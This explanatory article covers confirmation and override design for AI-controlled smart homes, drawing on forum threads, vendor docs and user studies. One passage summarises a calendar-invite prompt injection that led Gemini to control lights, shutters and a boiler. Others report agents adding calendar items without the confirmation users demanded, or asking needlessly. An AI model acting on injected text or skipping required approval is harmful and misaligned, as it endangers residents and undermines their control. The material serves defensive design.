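The Claude app itself asks the user for permission before Claude uses a tool, unless the user has chosen to always allow that tool. The permission applies to the tool rather than to a device. One tool can call any action in the home, so a user who always allows it after switching on a few lamps may also have allowed Claude to open the garage.

| What the user wants to do | Rule | Where the rule applies |
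|---|---|---|
| Unlock a door with Alexa | Off until the owner enables it, then a spoken code | Alexa |
| Open a lock, alarm or garage door with Google through Home Assistant | Blocked until the owner sets a code, then a spoken code | Home Assistant |
| Close or lock the same devices | No code | None |
| Unlock a door with Home Assistant's own assistant | Allowed if the lock is exposed | Home Assistant |
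| Control the home from Claude | Permission for each tool, unless always allowed | The Claude app |

### The boiler that is already on

A household can also write its own rule into the model's prompt. One Home Assistant user tried this with Gemini and described the result in a forum thread, *Looking for safe, consistent voice behavior*. If someone asked to turn on the boiler when it was already on, the user wanted the assistant to change nothing, explain this and wait for a yes or no. If the boiler was off, the assistant should turn it on. Gemini didn't always follow the instructions, so the user concluded that a prompt is "not reliable as a safety layer".

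Another user thought the rule was unnecessary, because turning on a device that is already on does nothing. That is true of a simple lamp. The first user replied that someone may have turned on the boiler for a limited time, and a second person may turn it on again without knowing it is already on. If the second command restarts or cancels a timer, the boiler could run much longer than either person expected.

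The repeated command also suggests that the speaker is wrong about the state of the home. With two lamps, Jin and colleagues' system would treat it as evidence that the user means the other lamp. Asking the user makes sense when there is a single boiler, because there is no other device to choose.

For a rule in the prompt to work, the model has to apply the rule, look up the boiler's state, hold back the command, ask the question and understand the answer. If it did each of these correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only about 90% of the time. The evidence here is one person's account of one model, and a newer model may follow the prompt more often, but the user would still have to notice any failures from what the boiler did.

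A Home Assistant script, which is a fixed sequence of actions, can make the check without the model. Home Assistant's *Exposing scripts to LLM conversation agents* explains that an exposed script becomes a tool for the model to call. For the boiler, the script could work like this:

1. Read the boiler's current state.
2. If it is off, turn it on and report that it is now on.
3. If it is on, ask through a speaker: "The boiler is already on. Do you still want to change it?"
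4. If the answer is yes, make the change, such as restarting the timer.
5. After any other answer, or none, leave the boiler alone and report that nothing has changed.

The owner then has to take the boiler off the list of exposed devices and expose only the script. Otherwise, the model can bypass the script and turn on the boiler directly, and the rule is no stronger than it was in the prompt. With only the script exposed, the model may still fail to call it, but then the boiler stays as it was. The owner should also decide what happens if the boiler has lost its connection and is reported as neither on nor off. Stopping with an error message is safer.

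Step 3 uses an action described in Home Assistant's *Ask question on satellite*. A satellite is a device with a microphone and a speaker. The owner writes the question and lists the accepted answers. Home Assistant compares the reply with the list and gives the script the name of the matching answer, or an empty name if nothing matches. No language model is involved, so a model can't misclassify "no, leave it" as approval.

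The drawback is that people don't always use the replies on the list. In *What happened to context?*, a user complained that an older method understood replies such as "yep, do that" and "of course", whereas the new action didn't seem to use a language model. This matters little for a boiler, because if the script doesn't recognise "of course", the boiler stays as it is and the user has to ask again.

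Scripts need separate handling for when nobody answers. A user in *Assist_satellite.ask_question how to handle no answer?* reported that a script could respond to silence only after they had set it to continue after an error. Without that setting, the script would presumably stop at the question, which is safe here, but nobody would hear an explanation. The script also has to specify which speaker plays the question. In a home with several speakers, a fixed choice could mean that the question plays in an empty kitchen while the user waits in the bathroom.

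A script could instead return a message to the model, such as "The boiler is already on, so ask the user first." The conversation would be more natural, and the model could handle more kinds of answer. But the script would then rely on the model to report the user's approval, and the model could report approval that the user never gave. For a boiler, it is better for the script to collect the answer itself.

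Automations can ask questions without waiting for a request. Home Assistant's *Start conversation on satellite* gives the example of a rule that checks the living room light at 11 p.m. and, only if it has been left on, asks whether to turn it off.

Writing a script for every risky device would be tedious. *Mesa-core*, a community project from 2026, instead puts such rules in a separate layer between AI agents and the home. Owners can set rules for a device, a room or a whole type of device. If several apply, the software uses the strictest, and it blocks anything it can't verify. For devices marked "ask first", it returns a request for confirmation instead of permission to act. It can also limit speaker volume after 10 p.m., much as Yu and colleagues proposed for televisions. This account is based on the project's own description rather than a test, and the rules have no effect on an agent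 that can reach the devices another way.

### Commands to every light

In another forum thread, *Disable "All Lights" actions?*, a Home Assistant user reported that when they asked for the lights in one room, the system sometimes switched every light in the home. Door codes would not prevent this. The user put the chance at about 3% and worried about waking other people in the house. At ten light commands a day, that would be about two mistakes a week.

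Other users proposed three solutions. One was to write clearer instructions for the model, which has the same weakness as the boiler prompt. Another was to add a sentence trigger that matches "turn all the lights" and does nothing. This works for those exact words, but the user couldn't predict every way the system might mishear a request. The third was to stop exposing the bedroom lights, but then nobody could deliberately control them by voice.

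The user wanted a hard block on commands without a specific target, and another participant replied that no such setting existed. A block would have suited this household because the user never wanted to turn on every light, so any command to do so was a mistake. In a home where somebody says "turn off everything" at bedtime, it would be better to require confirmation when a command affects more than a certain number of lights, which software can count without interpreting the sentence.

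Home Assistant has since added something close to this for automations and scripts. Nijhof (2026) announced in the November release notes, *2026.11*, that owners can exclude items from a target. A script can now turn off all the lights on a floor except those in the bedrooms, and it also leaves out any bedroom light the owner adds later. This makes a safe "all lights" script easy to write, but the model could still use its ordinary light tool instead, so the owner would also have to remove the bedroom lights from the list.

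After carrying out a command, Home Assistant's non-AI assistant plays a short beep instead of a spoken reply if all the changes are in the same room as the speaker. A user who expects a beep but hears a sentence has reason to suspect that the command affected more than intended. The beep isn't available when a language model handles the request, where mistakes may be harder to predict.

### Siri's two kinds of question

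Apple gives app developers separate tools for confirmation and for clarifying questions. In *Structuring Multi-Step Confirmations and Disambiguation in Siri Voice UX*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer asked how Siri could check with the user before deleting 42 database entries, and how it could read out a list when several programs matched a request. An Apple engineer recommended requestConfirmation for getting the user's approval of a specific action, and requestDisambiguation for having the user choose from a list the app builds at that moment.

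In a home with two lamps, a lighting app could use the second function to ask which one "turn off the light" refers to. The app would supply the options, "living room" and "balcony", from its own records, so Siri couldn't offer a lamp that doesn't exist. A garage app could use the first function to ask "Open the garage door?" before sending the command. Both apps would call the function in their code for the action, so the question wouldn't depend on a model following an instruction to ask.

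Siri may also ask for confirmation by itself in apps that use App Schemas, Apple's standard descriptions of common actions and objects. According to the engineer, Siri "may automatically confirm" actions with side effects, such as deletions, and may have the user choose between matching items before the app's code starts. Because Siri may not ask, a developer whose app opens garage doors should request confirmation in the app. If Siri asks as well, the user could have to approve the same command twice, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

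### Learning from people who try again

Someone has to write all of these rules in advance. Amazon has also worked on learning from what users do when Alexa gets something wrong, which is often to interrupt it or rephrase the request. In *Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI Agents*, Ponnusamy, Roshan Ghias and colleagues (2020) used these second attempts to correct the first ones automatically.

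Their system pools anonymised requests from millions of users and treats each conversation as a path that ends in success or failure (an absorbing Markov chain). Suppose Alexa hears "turn on the lamb" from 100 people. If 60 of them then say "turn on the lamp" and this works for 54, the path through "lamp" succeeds 54% of the time. If no other path does better, the system learns to replace "lamb" with "lamp" before acting, so later users don't have to repeat themselves.

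In live tests, the system improved 11.8 requests for every one it made worse, and it cut the failure rate by more than 30% for the requests it reworded. About one in thirteen changed results was therefore worse. The benefit justifies that risk for music, which makes up much of what people ask of a smart speaker, but it would not for door locks.

Once Alexa learns to replace "lamb" with "lamp", people stop correcting the mistake, so their later behaviour reflects the replacement instead of the original error. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI*, found that ignoring this effect made the older method worse over time. It could keep bad replacements and lose good ones. Their revised version tracks how well each replacement performs and reduced failures by up to 31%.

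Inferred feedback of this kind takes no extra effort from the user, but its meaning is uncertain. Someone who says "turn on the lamp" and then "turn off the lamp" may be correcting a mistake or may have changed their mind. Someone who gives up and walks to the switch makes no second request. A user who says "No, I meant the store room light" explicitly tells the system both that it was wrong and what it should have done.

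Alexa and Trail are also suited to correcting different mistakes. Alexa can learn from millions of users that "lamb" means "lamp", but not which lamp one family calls "the pantry lamp". Trail can learn that from a single sentence, but it then has no data from other users to outweigh a mistake.

### When the new assistants failed

News reports of assistant failures often describe an assistant that did nothing. In *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, an article for The Verge, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy (2025) described asking Alexa+ to run a coffee machine routine. It had not run the routine reliably since the upgrade from the older Alexa, and it gave a different excuse almost every time. This is one reviewer's experience, but older assistants handled fixed commands like named routines well, which is a good argument for Home Assistant's option of trying ordinary commands before involving the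 model.

Security researchers demonstrated a more serious failure in August 2025, which Matt Burgess described in the Wired article *Hackers Hijacked Google's Gemini AI With a Poisoned Calendar Invite to Take Over a Smart Home*. The researchers hid instructions in a calendar invitation and then asked Gemini to summarise the week's events. The instructions had Gemini wait until the user wrote something harmless, such as "thanks", before controlling devices through Google Home. In an apartment in Tel Aviv, the researchers used such attacks to turn off lights, open shutters and switch on a boiler.

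Google responded that it knew of no real attacks of this kind and had introduced several defences, including more requests for user confirmation. This is sensible, because other text the model reads, including an attacker's, may override a rule in the prompt. If the software had required confirmation, the resident would have had a chance to object to the boiler command.

The forum user's script would not have helped in that apartment. It requires confirmation only when the boiler is already on, so if the boiler was off, the script would have switched it on without confirmation. It protects against mistakes by a resident who doesn't know the state of the home, but stopping an attacker would require confirmation every time the boiler is switched on.

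*2026.12*, the December release notes (Nijhof, 2026), acknowledged that a television could wake Home Assistant's voice devices with something that sounded like "Okay Nabu" and turn on the lights when nobody had made a request. Home Assistant now has an optional preview feature that sends the sound to a larger wake-word model for a second check. If that model doesn't detect the wake word, nothing happens. The check doesn't ask the user to confirm anything.

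## Thermostats, blinds and medication: when people step in

Much of the evidence on what people do after months of living with a device that acts by itself comes from thermostats and window blinds, and most of it predates language models. These older devices followed schedules, sensors or signals from an electricity company. Someone who disagreed had to override the device, which means manually changing or cancelling what it had done.

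These studies can show how soon people react to an unwanted setting, what a device wrongly learns from the reaction, and when people switch the automation off. Those findings probably still apply to language models, because a cold bedroom is just as unpleasant whichever software chose the temperature. However, the studies cannot show how often a language model misunderstands a request.

### The thermostat that remembered a visitor

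Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people from 19 US households that had installed a Nest, the country's first mass-market thermostat with machine learning. Ten of the households also kept a diary, most for about three weeks. In 18 of the 19 homes, a man was in charge of the thermostat. Participants were mostly affluent and good with technology, so they were probably better at correcting a device than most people.

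The Nest had two automatic functions. Auto-Schedule built a heating and cooling schedule from the changes people made. It produced the first version in about a week and kept adapting it afterwards. Auto-Away switched to an energy-saving temperature when the thermostat's sensor had detected no movement for about two hours.

Auto-Schedule could treat a temporary change as a habit. One man turned the temperature down because his pregnant daughter was visiting and disliked the heat, and the Nest added the change to its schedule. He had been pleased with the thermostat in February, but by August he said he felt like he had "lost control over it" and was thinking of removing it.

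Some participants corrected the schedule by deleting entries or rewriting it by hand. One father set it manually from the start so that the Nest wouldn't learn from relatives who he thought set the temperature too high or too low. Another man played with his new thermostat all week and found the resulting schedule "all over the map". He erased it and limited himself to three changes a day. When he later deleted the temporary changes that the Nest had stored, it stopped learning. He never found out why and assumed it was his fault.

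Yang and Newman write that more than half of the participants thought the Nest thermostat remembered their settings well enough, but they list only nine such people out of 23, and eight who thought the learning worked badly. Many of the satisfied users had regular routines, which are easier to learn.

A man working at home noticed that the room had reached about 80°F (27°C) because his thermostat's Auto-Away feature had failed to detect him. He set the thermostat back to 73°F and turned Auto-Away off, but for the next six hours he still walked past once an hour in case it needed to sense him. A week later, he found that the air conditioner had run all day while he was out. He regretted turning off Auto-Away, which would have saved energy on days like that, but he left it off because he expected it to fail again.

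People also paid less attention over time. At first, many enjoyed checking the record of when their heating or cooling had run, but most looked at it less often once they had settled on a schedule. A system that relies on residents to notice its mistakes therefore gets less supervision after the first few weeks, even if it keeps learning.

Yang and Newman suggest letting people mark a change as an exception that the device should not learn, but they note that people don't always know at the time whether a change is exceptional. Marking an exception is easier in ordinary language. "Make it cooler while my daughter is here" includes the reason and the time limit, which turning a dial does not. The software still has to store that limit, and the IoTGPT paper doesn't describe a way to do this.

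### When the electricity company changes the temperature

In a demand-response programme, an electricity company briefly adjusts customers' thermostats to reduce demand on the grid. On a hot afternoon, it might let homes get a few degrees warmer. Customers agree in advance to these changes but don't request each one, and they can usually override them.

In *A data-driven study of thermostat overrides during demand response events*, Sarran and colleagues (2021) analysed data from 6,389 connected thermostats in North America in the summer of 2019. A typical event began at about 3 p.m. and lasted three hours. The overall override rate was 12.9%. Four factors were particularly useful for predicting it: how often the household normally changed its thermostat, the outdoor temperature, the length of the event, and the household's earlier experience of such events.

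*Factors Affecting Override Behavior during Demand Flexibility from High-Resolution Smart Thermostat Data*, which covers about 5,000 US households, also identifies temperature and past events as important, along with housing type and previous overrides. A home assistant could use this kind of history to decide when to ask for confirmation, so the same heating change might need it in one home and not in another.

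Override rates differ widely between programmes. The opt-out rate in a US pilot was 13% in summer and 6% in winter, according to *Shifting Space Conditioning Load* (2021). In *Exploring thermostat override behavior during direct load control events*, which uses data donated by ecobee thermostat owners, users overrode 35% of the company's interventions. Differences in weather, temperature changes and customers could all contribute to the gap, so none of these figures is a general rate at which people reject automatic commands.

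The override rate is also a poor guide to how much of the savings is lost. Sarran and colleagues found that the proportion of expected savings the electricity company lost to overrides roughly matched the override rate. Craig, Vaishnav and Wildstein, in *Quantifying the Impact of Participant Override Behavior*, found a similar override rate, about 15% of participants, but a 50% loss in cooling savings. By the last hour of an event, overrides had pushed demand for cooling above what it would have been without the programme. Craig and colleagues also found that people overrode short and long events at similar rates, whereas Sarran and colleagues found that duration mattered.

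*Data-driven Identification of Occupant Thermostat-Behavior Dynamics* describes a model of how long people take to react, trained on data from 27,764 thermostats. On average, people who change the setting by 2°F (about 1°C) do so after roughly 30 minutes, and those who change it by 8°F do so after about 15. People seem to respond faster when they are more uncomfortable.

An assistant that treats silence as approval can record a success too soon. If it does so five minutes after setting the bedroom to 20°C, most of the people who will object haven't done so yet. Waiting a few seconds may be enough for a lamp, because the result is visible at once, but people may not react to an unlocked back door until morning, if at all.

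### Blinds with the automation switched off

The residents with thermostats could usually cancel one change and leave the automation running. In a Dutch study of motorised exterior blinds, office workers could also override a single movement, but in a majority of the offices they turned the automatic mode off permanently. The study, *Building automation and perceived control* by Meerbeek, te Kulve and colleagues (2014), recorded the use of the blinds in 40 offices for five months.

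The researchers recorded 3,433 adjustments, and users initiated 73.6% of them. This figure mixes corrections with ordinary use of the blinds, since every adjustment is manual in an office with the automatic mode off, so it is not the share of automatic movements that people rejected. Users tended to lower the blinds more on sunny days and less on cloudy ones, although the correlations were modest (0.35 and −0.28).

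*Impact of blinds usage on energy consumption* (Meerbeek, van Druenen and colleagues, 2014) used the field data to simulate heating and cooling in the same building. Average daily energy use was about three times as high for the groups that controlled the blinds manually as for those who kept the automatic mode. The workers may not have known this, and a worker with the sun on their screen has a good reason to put being able to read it ahead of saving energy.

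Taking control didn't clearly make the workers more comfortable. Those who used the manual mode rated their comfort slightly lower than those who kept the automatic mode. But this doesn't show that taking control made anyone less comfortable, because people chose their own mode. Workers in rooms with bad glare may have been less comfortable to begin with and also more likely to turn the automation off.

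*Our Inherent Desire for Control* (2017) reports a contrasting result from a comparison of two office rooms, one where people could open the window and set the shading and one that was fully automated. People were more satisfied with manual control, and full automation seemed to make them more aware of their surroundings, including what made them uncomfortable. The two findings are compatible, because even the Dutch workers who kept the automatic mode could override it, whereas people in the fully automated room could not. Perhaps having a working override matters more for satisfaction than using it often.

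A total also doesn't show which commands people dislike. *Automatic vs Manual Control Strategy for Window Blinds and Ceiling Lights* (Lolli, Nocente and colleagues, 2019) cites earlier research by Reinhart and Voss in which people reversed 88% of automatic lowerings but accepted automatic raising. Averaging the two would have made the system look mediocre, when the better conclusion was to automate raising and leave lowering to the occupant. For the same reason, a home assistant should keep separate records for locking and unlocking.

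Better information can reduce overrides without changing the automation. Meerbeek, de Bakker and colleagues (2016), in *Automated blinds with light feedback to increase occupant satisfaction and energy saving*, ran two experiments with a virtual window. People made fewer corrections and were more satisfied when the blinds used light to show their current status and next action. A voice assistant could similarly make a short announcement, such as "Closing the blinds because of the sun", which leaves time to object but doesn't require an answer.

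### Why a low override count is ambiguous

A developer who sees few overrides in a log may conclude that people are happy. The thermostat and blind studies suggest several other explanations:

| Why nobody overrides the device | Example | What would help to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| The setting suits them | Nest users with regular routines | An occasional question about comfort |
| Nobody is home | A demand-response event at 3 p.m. | Occupancy data |
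| They find the control confusing | A woman who put on a sweatshirt instead of adjusting her old thermostat | Whether they have ever used the control |
| They haven't noticed the problem | A household whose Auto-Away had failed for days | Energy use while the home is empty |
| They have given up | A Nest owner who felt the device did only "what it wants to do" | An interview |
| They have switched off the automation | The majority of the Dutch offices | A record of the mode |

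The woman in the sweatshirt was one of Yang and Newman's participants. Her thermostat's log would have suggested that her household was content with its air conditioning all summer. When she got a Nest, she found it easy to adjust from her phone, so she probably made more changes as her experience improved. Someone else checked the Nest from bed and turned up the heat on an iPad. Overrides can therefore increase because the controls have improved, even if the quality of the automatic decisions hasn't changed.

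Turning the automation off distorts the override count most. Suppose 60 of 100 offices switch off their automatic blinds in the first week. In the other 40, the blinds then move 1,000 times and people reverse 50 of those movements. The logged override rate is 5%, although most offices have rejected the system. This rate also looks better than the first week's, because the people who objected most no longer contribute to it.

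When people give up on a home assistant and use the dial, the log shows no failed request, as with Alexa's rephrased requests. If one resident changes a setting that another requested, the log may record their disagreement as a correction. At a minimum, a useful log would record every automatic command, whether anyone was home, whether the automation was on, and any manual change in the following hour. Occasional interviews would still be necessary to learn whether residents who change nothing are content or resigned.

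### Confirm, undo or automate a medicine record

Questionnaires can reveal preferences that an override log leaves out. *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (You and Zhou, 2026) tested three versions of a system that recognises a medicine and records that the user has taken it. In the first, the user started recognition and confirmed the result before the system saved it. The second saved the result automatically but offered an undo button. The third started recognition by itself, saved the result and gave no routine chance to undo it.

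Participants tried each version in a laboratory with empty containers or placebos. They took a medicine on time, responded late to a reminder, and picked up the wrong container. Of the 53 people who responded, 32 completed all three versions. The ratings below are averages out of 5, and a higher interruption score means the system felt more intrusive.

| | Confirmation | Automatic with undo | Fully automatic |
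|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked first | 12 people | 17 people | 3 people |
| Safety and reassurance | 4.22 | 4.09 | 3.22 |
| Overall satisfaction | 4.06 | 4.31 | 3.22 |
| Interruption | 3.06 | 3.31 | 2.62 |

The fully automatic version was the least intrusive and the least popular. The differences between the other two were too small to show which people preferred. The undo version felt no less intrusive than the one that asked for confirmation, perhaps because people still had to read the message and decide whether to press the button.

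The experiment doesn't show exactly what people disliked about full automation, because the third version differed from the second in two ways. It started the recognition by itself, and it had no undo button. A fully automatic version with an undo button might have scored much better.

You and Zhou also asked which steps the system should automate and which it should confirm. Sending reminders received the most votes for automation (25). For confirmation, people most often chose warnings about an incorrect dose (20) and detection of a wrong medicine (18). Routine logging received 18 votes for each, so either default would annoy many people.

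Interviews with 11 older participants help to explain the split. Five preferred full automation, three preferred undo and three preferred confirmation. Those who favoured full automation mentioned busy routines, poor memory and difficulty with small buttons. Pressing "confirm" several times a day takes effort for someone whose hands shake. Those who favoured confirmation were more worried about continuous monitoring and where their data went. Some supporters of full automation still wanted to make certain decisions themselves, such as changes to a prescription.

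Only three people ranked full automation first in the whole comparison, so at least two of these five interviewees either did not complete all three versions or answered differently in conversation. Such preferences may depend on how someone asks about them, which is a reason to let people change the setting later.

Undo suits this system well because the automatic action is an entry in a record, but it can't reverse a dose. If someone opens a container, gets distracted and never takes the pill, the record may show that they took it, and a relative who checks it will see nothing wrong. Similarly, undoing an unlock command locks the door again but doesn't remove anyone who has already come in.

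### "Always get my confirmation"

Some people tell a system explicitly when they want it to ask. In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, Oh, Do and colleagues (2026) tested how trust changes when an AI agent ignores such an instruction. Thirty students and professionals, all familiar with language models, read simulated logs of a week with an agent and imagined being the user. The tasks involved calendars, shopping and deliveries rather than home devices.

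In one log, the user tells the agent to always get confirmation before adding a study session to the calendar. On day 2, the agent proposes a session, waits for approval and adds it. On day 4, it adds another session and tells the user only afterwards. The second session doesn't conflict with anything in the calendar. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 5 on days 2, 4 and 7.

Trust fell by 1.86 points on average when an agent that had followed the user's preference then ignored it, but rose by only 1.27 points when an agent went from ignoring the preference to following it. In logs where the agent behaved well, then badly, then well again, trust began at 4.43 and recovered to only 3.43, even though participants rated the final action 4.71 for appropriateness. One participant saw no "major harm in the end" but still trusted the agent less.

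The logs also included the opposite mistake, in which the user had delegated a task but the agent kept asking. Oh and colleagues compared the two mistakes by having participants choose between an agent that respected the user's preference but left out a detail and one that ignored the preference but did complete work. When the user had required approval, participants chose the agent that asked 68.3% of the time. When the user had delegated the task, they chose the agent that acted without asking only 15% of the time, and otherwise accepted a needless question to get complete work.

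This is useful evidence about the two costs in the expected-cost rule. People considered an unapproved action worse than a small mistake, and a small mistake worse than an unnecessary question. However, they read each log in one sitting instead of answering the questions while cooking, so the results probably underestimate how annoying the questions would become. IoTGPT's user studies have the same weakness because they also relied on short sessions.

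Current agents don't reliably follow such preferences. In a simulation by the same researchers, the best model, Claude Opus 5, took the approach the user preferred in 52.4% of cases, and the others did so in 39% to 51%. The agents did better with users who wanted to review proposals than with users who wanted to delegate, which suggests that asking too often was a large part of the problem. Language models acting as judges still gave Claude Opus 5 more than 4.5 out of 5 for being understandable and competent, so a developer who relied on them could miss a fault that people in the study noticed after one incident.

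Trust does not fully recover, which is another reason to have ordinary software enforce a rule such as "always ask before you unlock the door" instead of relying on the model.

### The fiftieth confirmation

Enforcing the rule creates a different risk, because a household that gets the same question every time may start approving commands without reading it. You and Zhou's participants each saw only a few confirmations, too few to form that habit. Some older participants told interviewers that they already found repeated confirmation tiring, which might lead to the habit, but the study didn't measure whether participants approved wrong commands.

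A more accurate model could make residents more likely to approve commands without listening, because each correct proposal gives them another reason to stop paying attention. Suppose a household gives two unlock commands a day, the system asks the residents to confirm each one, and the proposed command is right 98% of the time. The residents then hear a wrong proposal about once every 25 days, after approving roughly 49 correct ones.

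The expected-cost rule shows how much depends on their attention. Let a be the share of wrong commands that people catch when asked. Asking prevents an average loss of a × (1 − p) × L and costs c, so a confirmation is worthwhile when

a × (1 − p) × L > c.

With the earlier figures for the lock, L is 100 and c is 1. If the model is right 90% of the time, confirmation is worthwhile as long as people catch more than 10% of the mistakes. If it is right 98% of the time, they have to catch more than half. The improved model makes fewer mistakes, but the remaining confirmations are useful only if the household stays attentive.

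People can also answer a repeated prompt without knowing what else their answer does. One Nest owner in Yang and Newman's study had often pressed the thermostat to indicate that someone was home after Auto-Away switched on by mistake. When Auto-Away later stopped switching on, he suspected that he had trained it wrongly by pressing too often. Months later, he decided that the thermostat was in a bad place to detect movement. He had no way to check either explanation. If answering "yes" to unlocking the door also trains an assistant to unlock it without asking next time, the prompt should include that information.

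Researchers could find evidence of careless approval in a real home without staging any mistakes. If someone approves an unlock command and locks the same door ten seconds later, before anybody has opened it, they probably approved something they didn't want. One such reversal proves little, since people change their minds. But if reversals become more common after the first month while the model's accuracy stays the same, the household has probably stopped listening to the assistant's questions. The assistant could then put the action first, as in "Unlock the back door?", or require the resident to name the door instead of saying yes.
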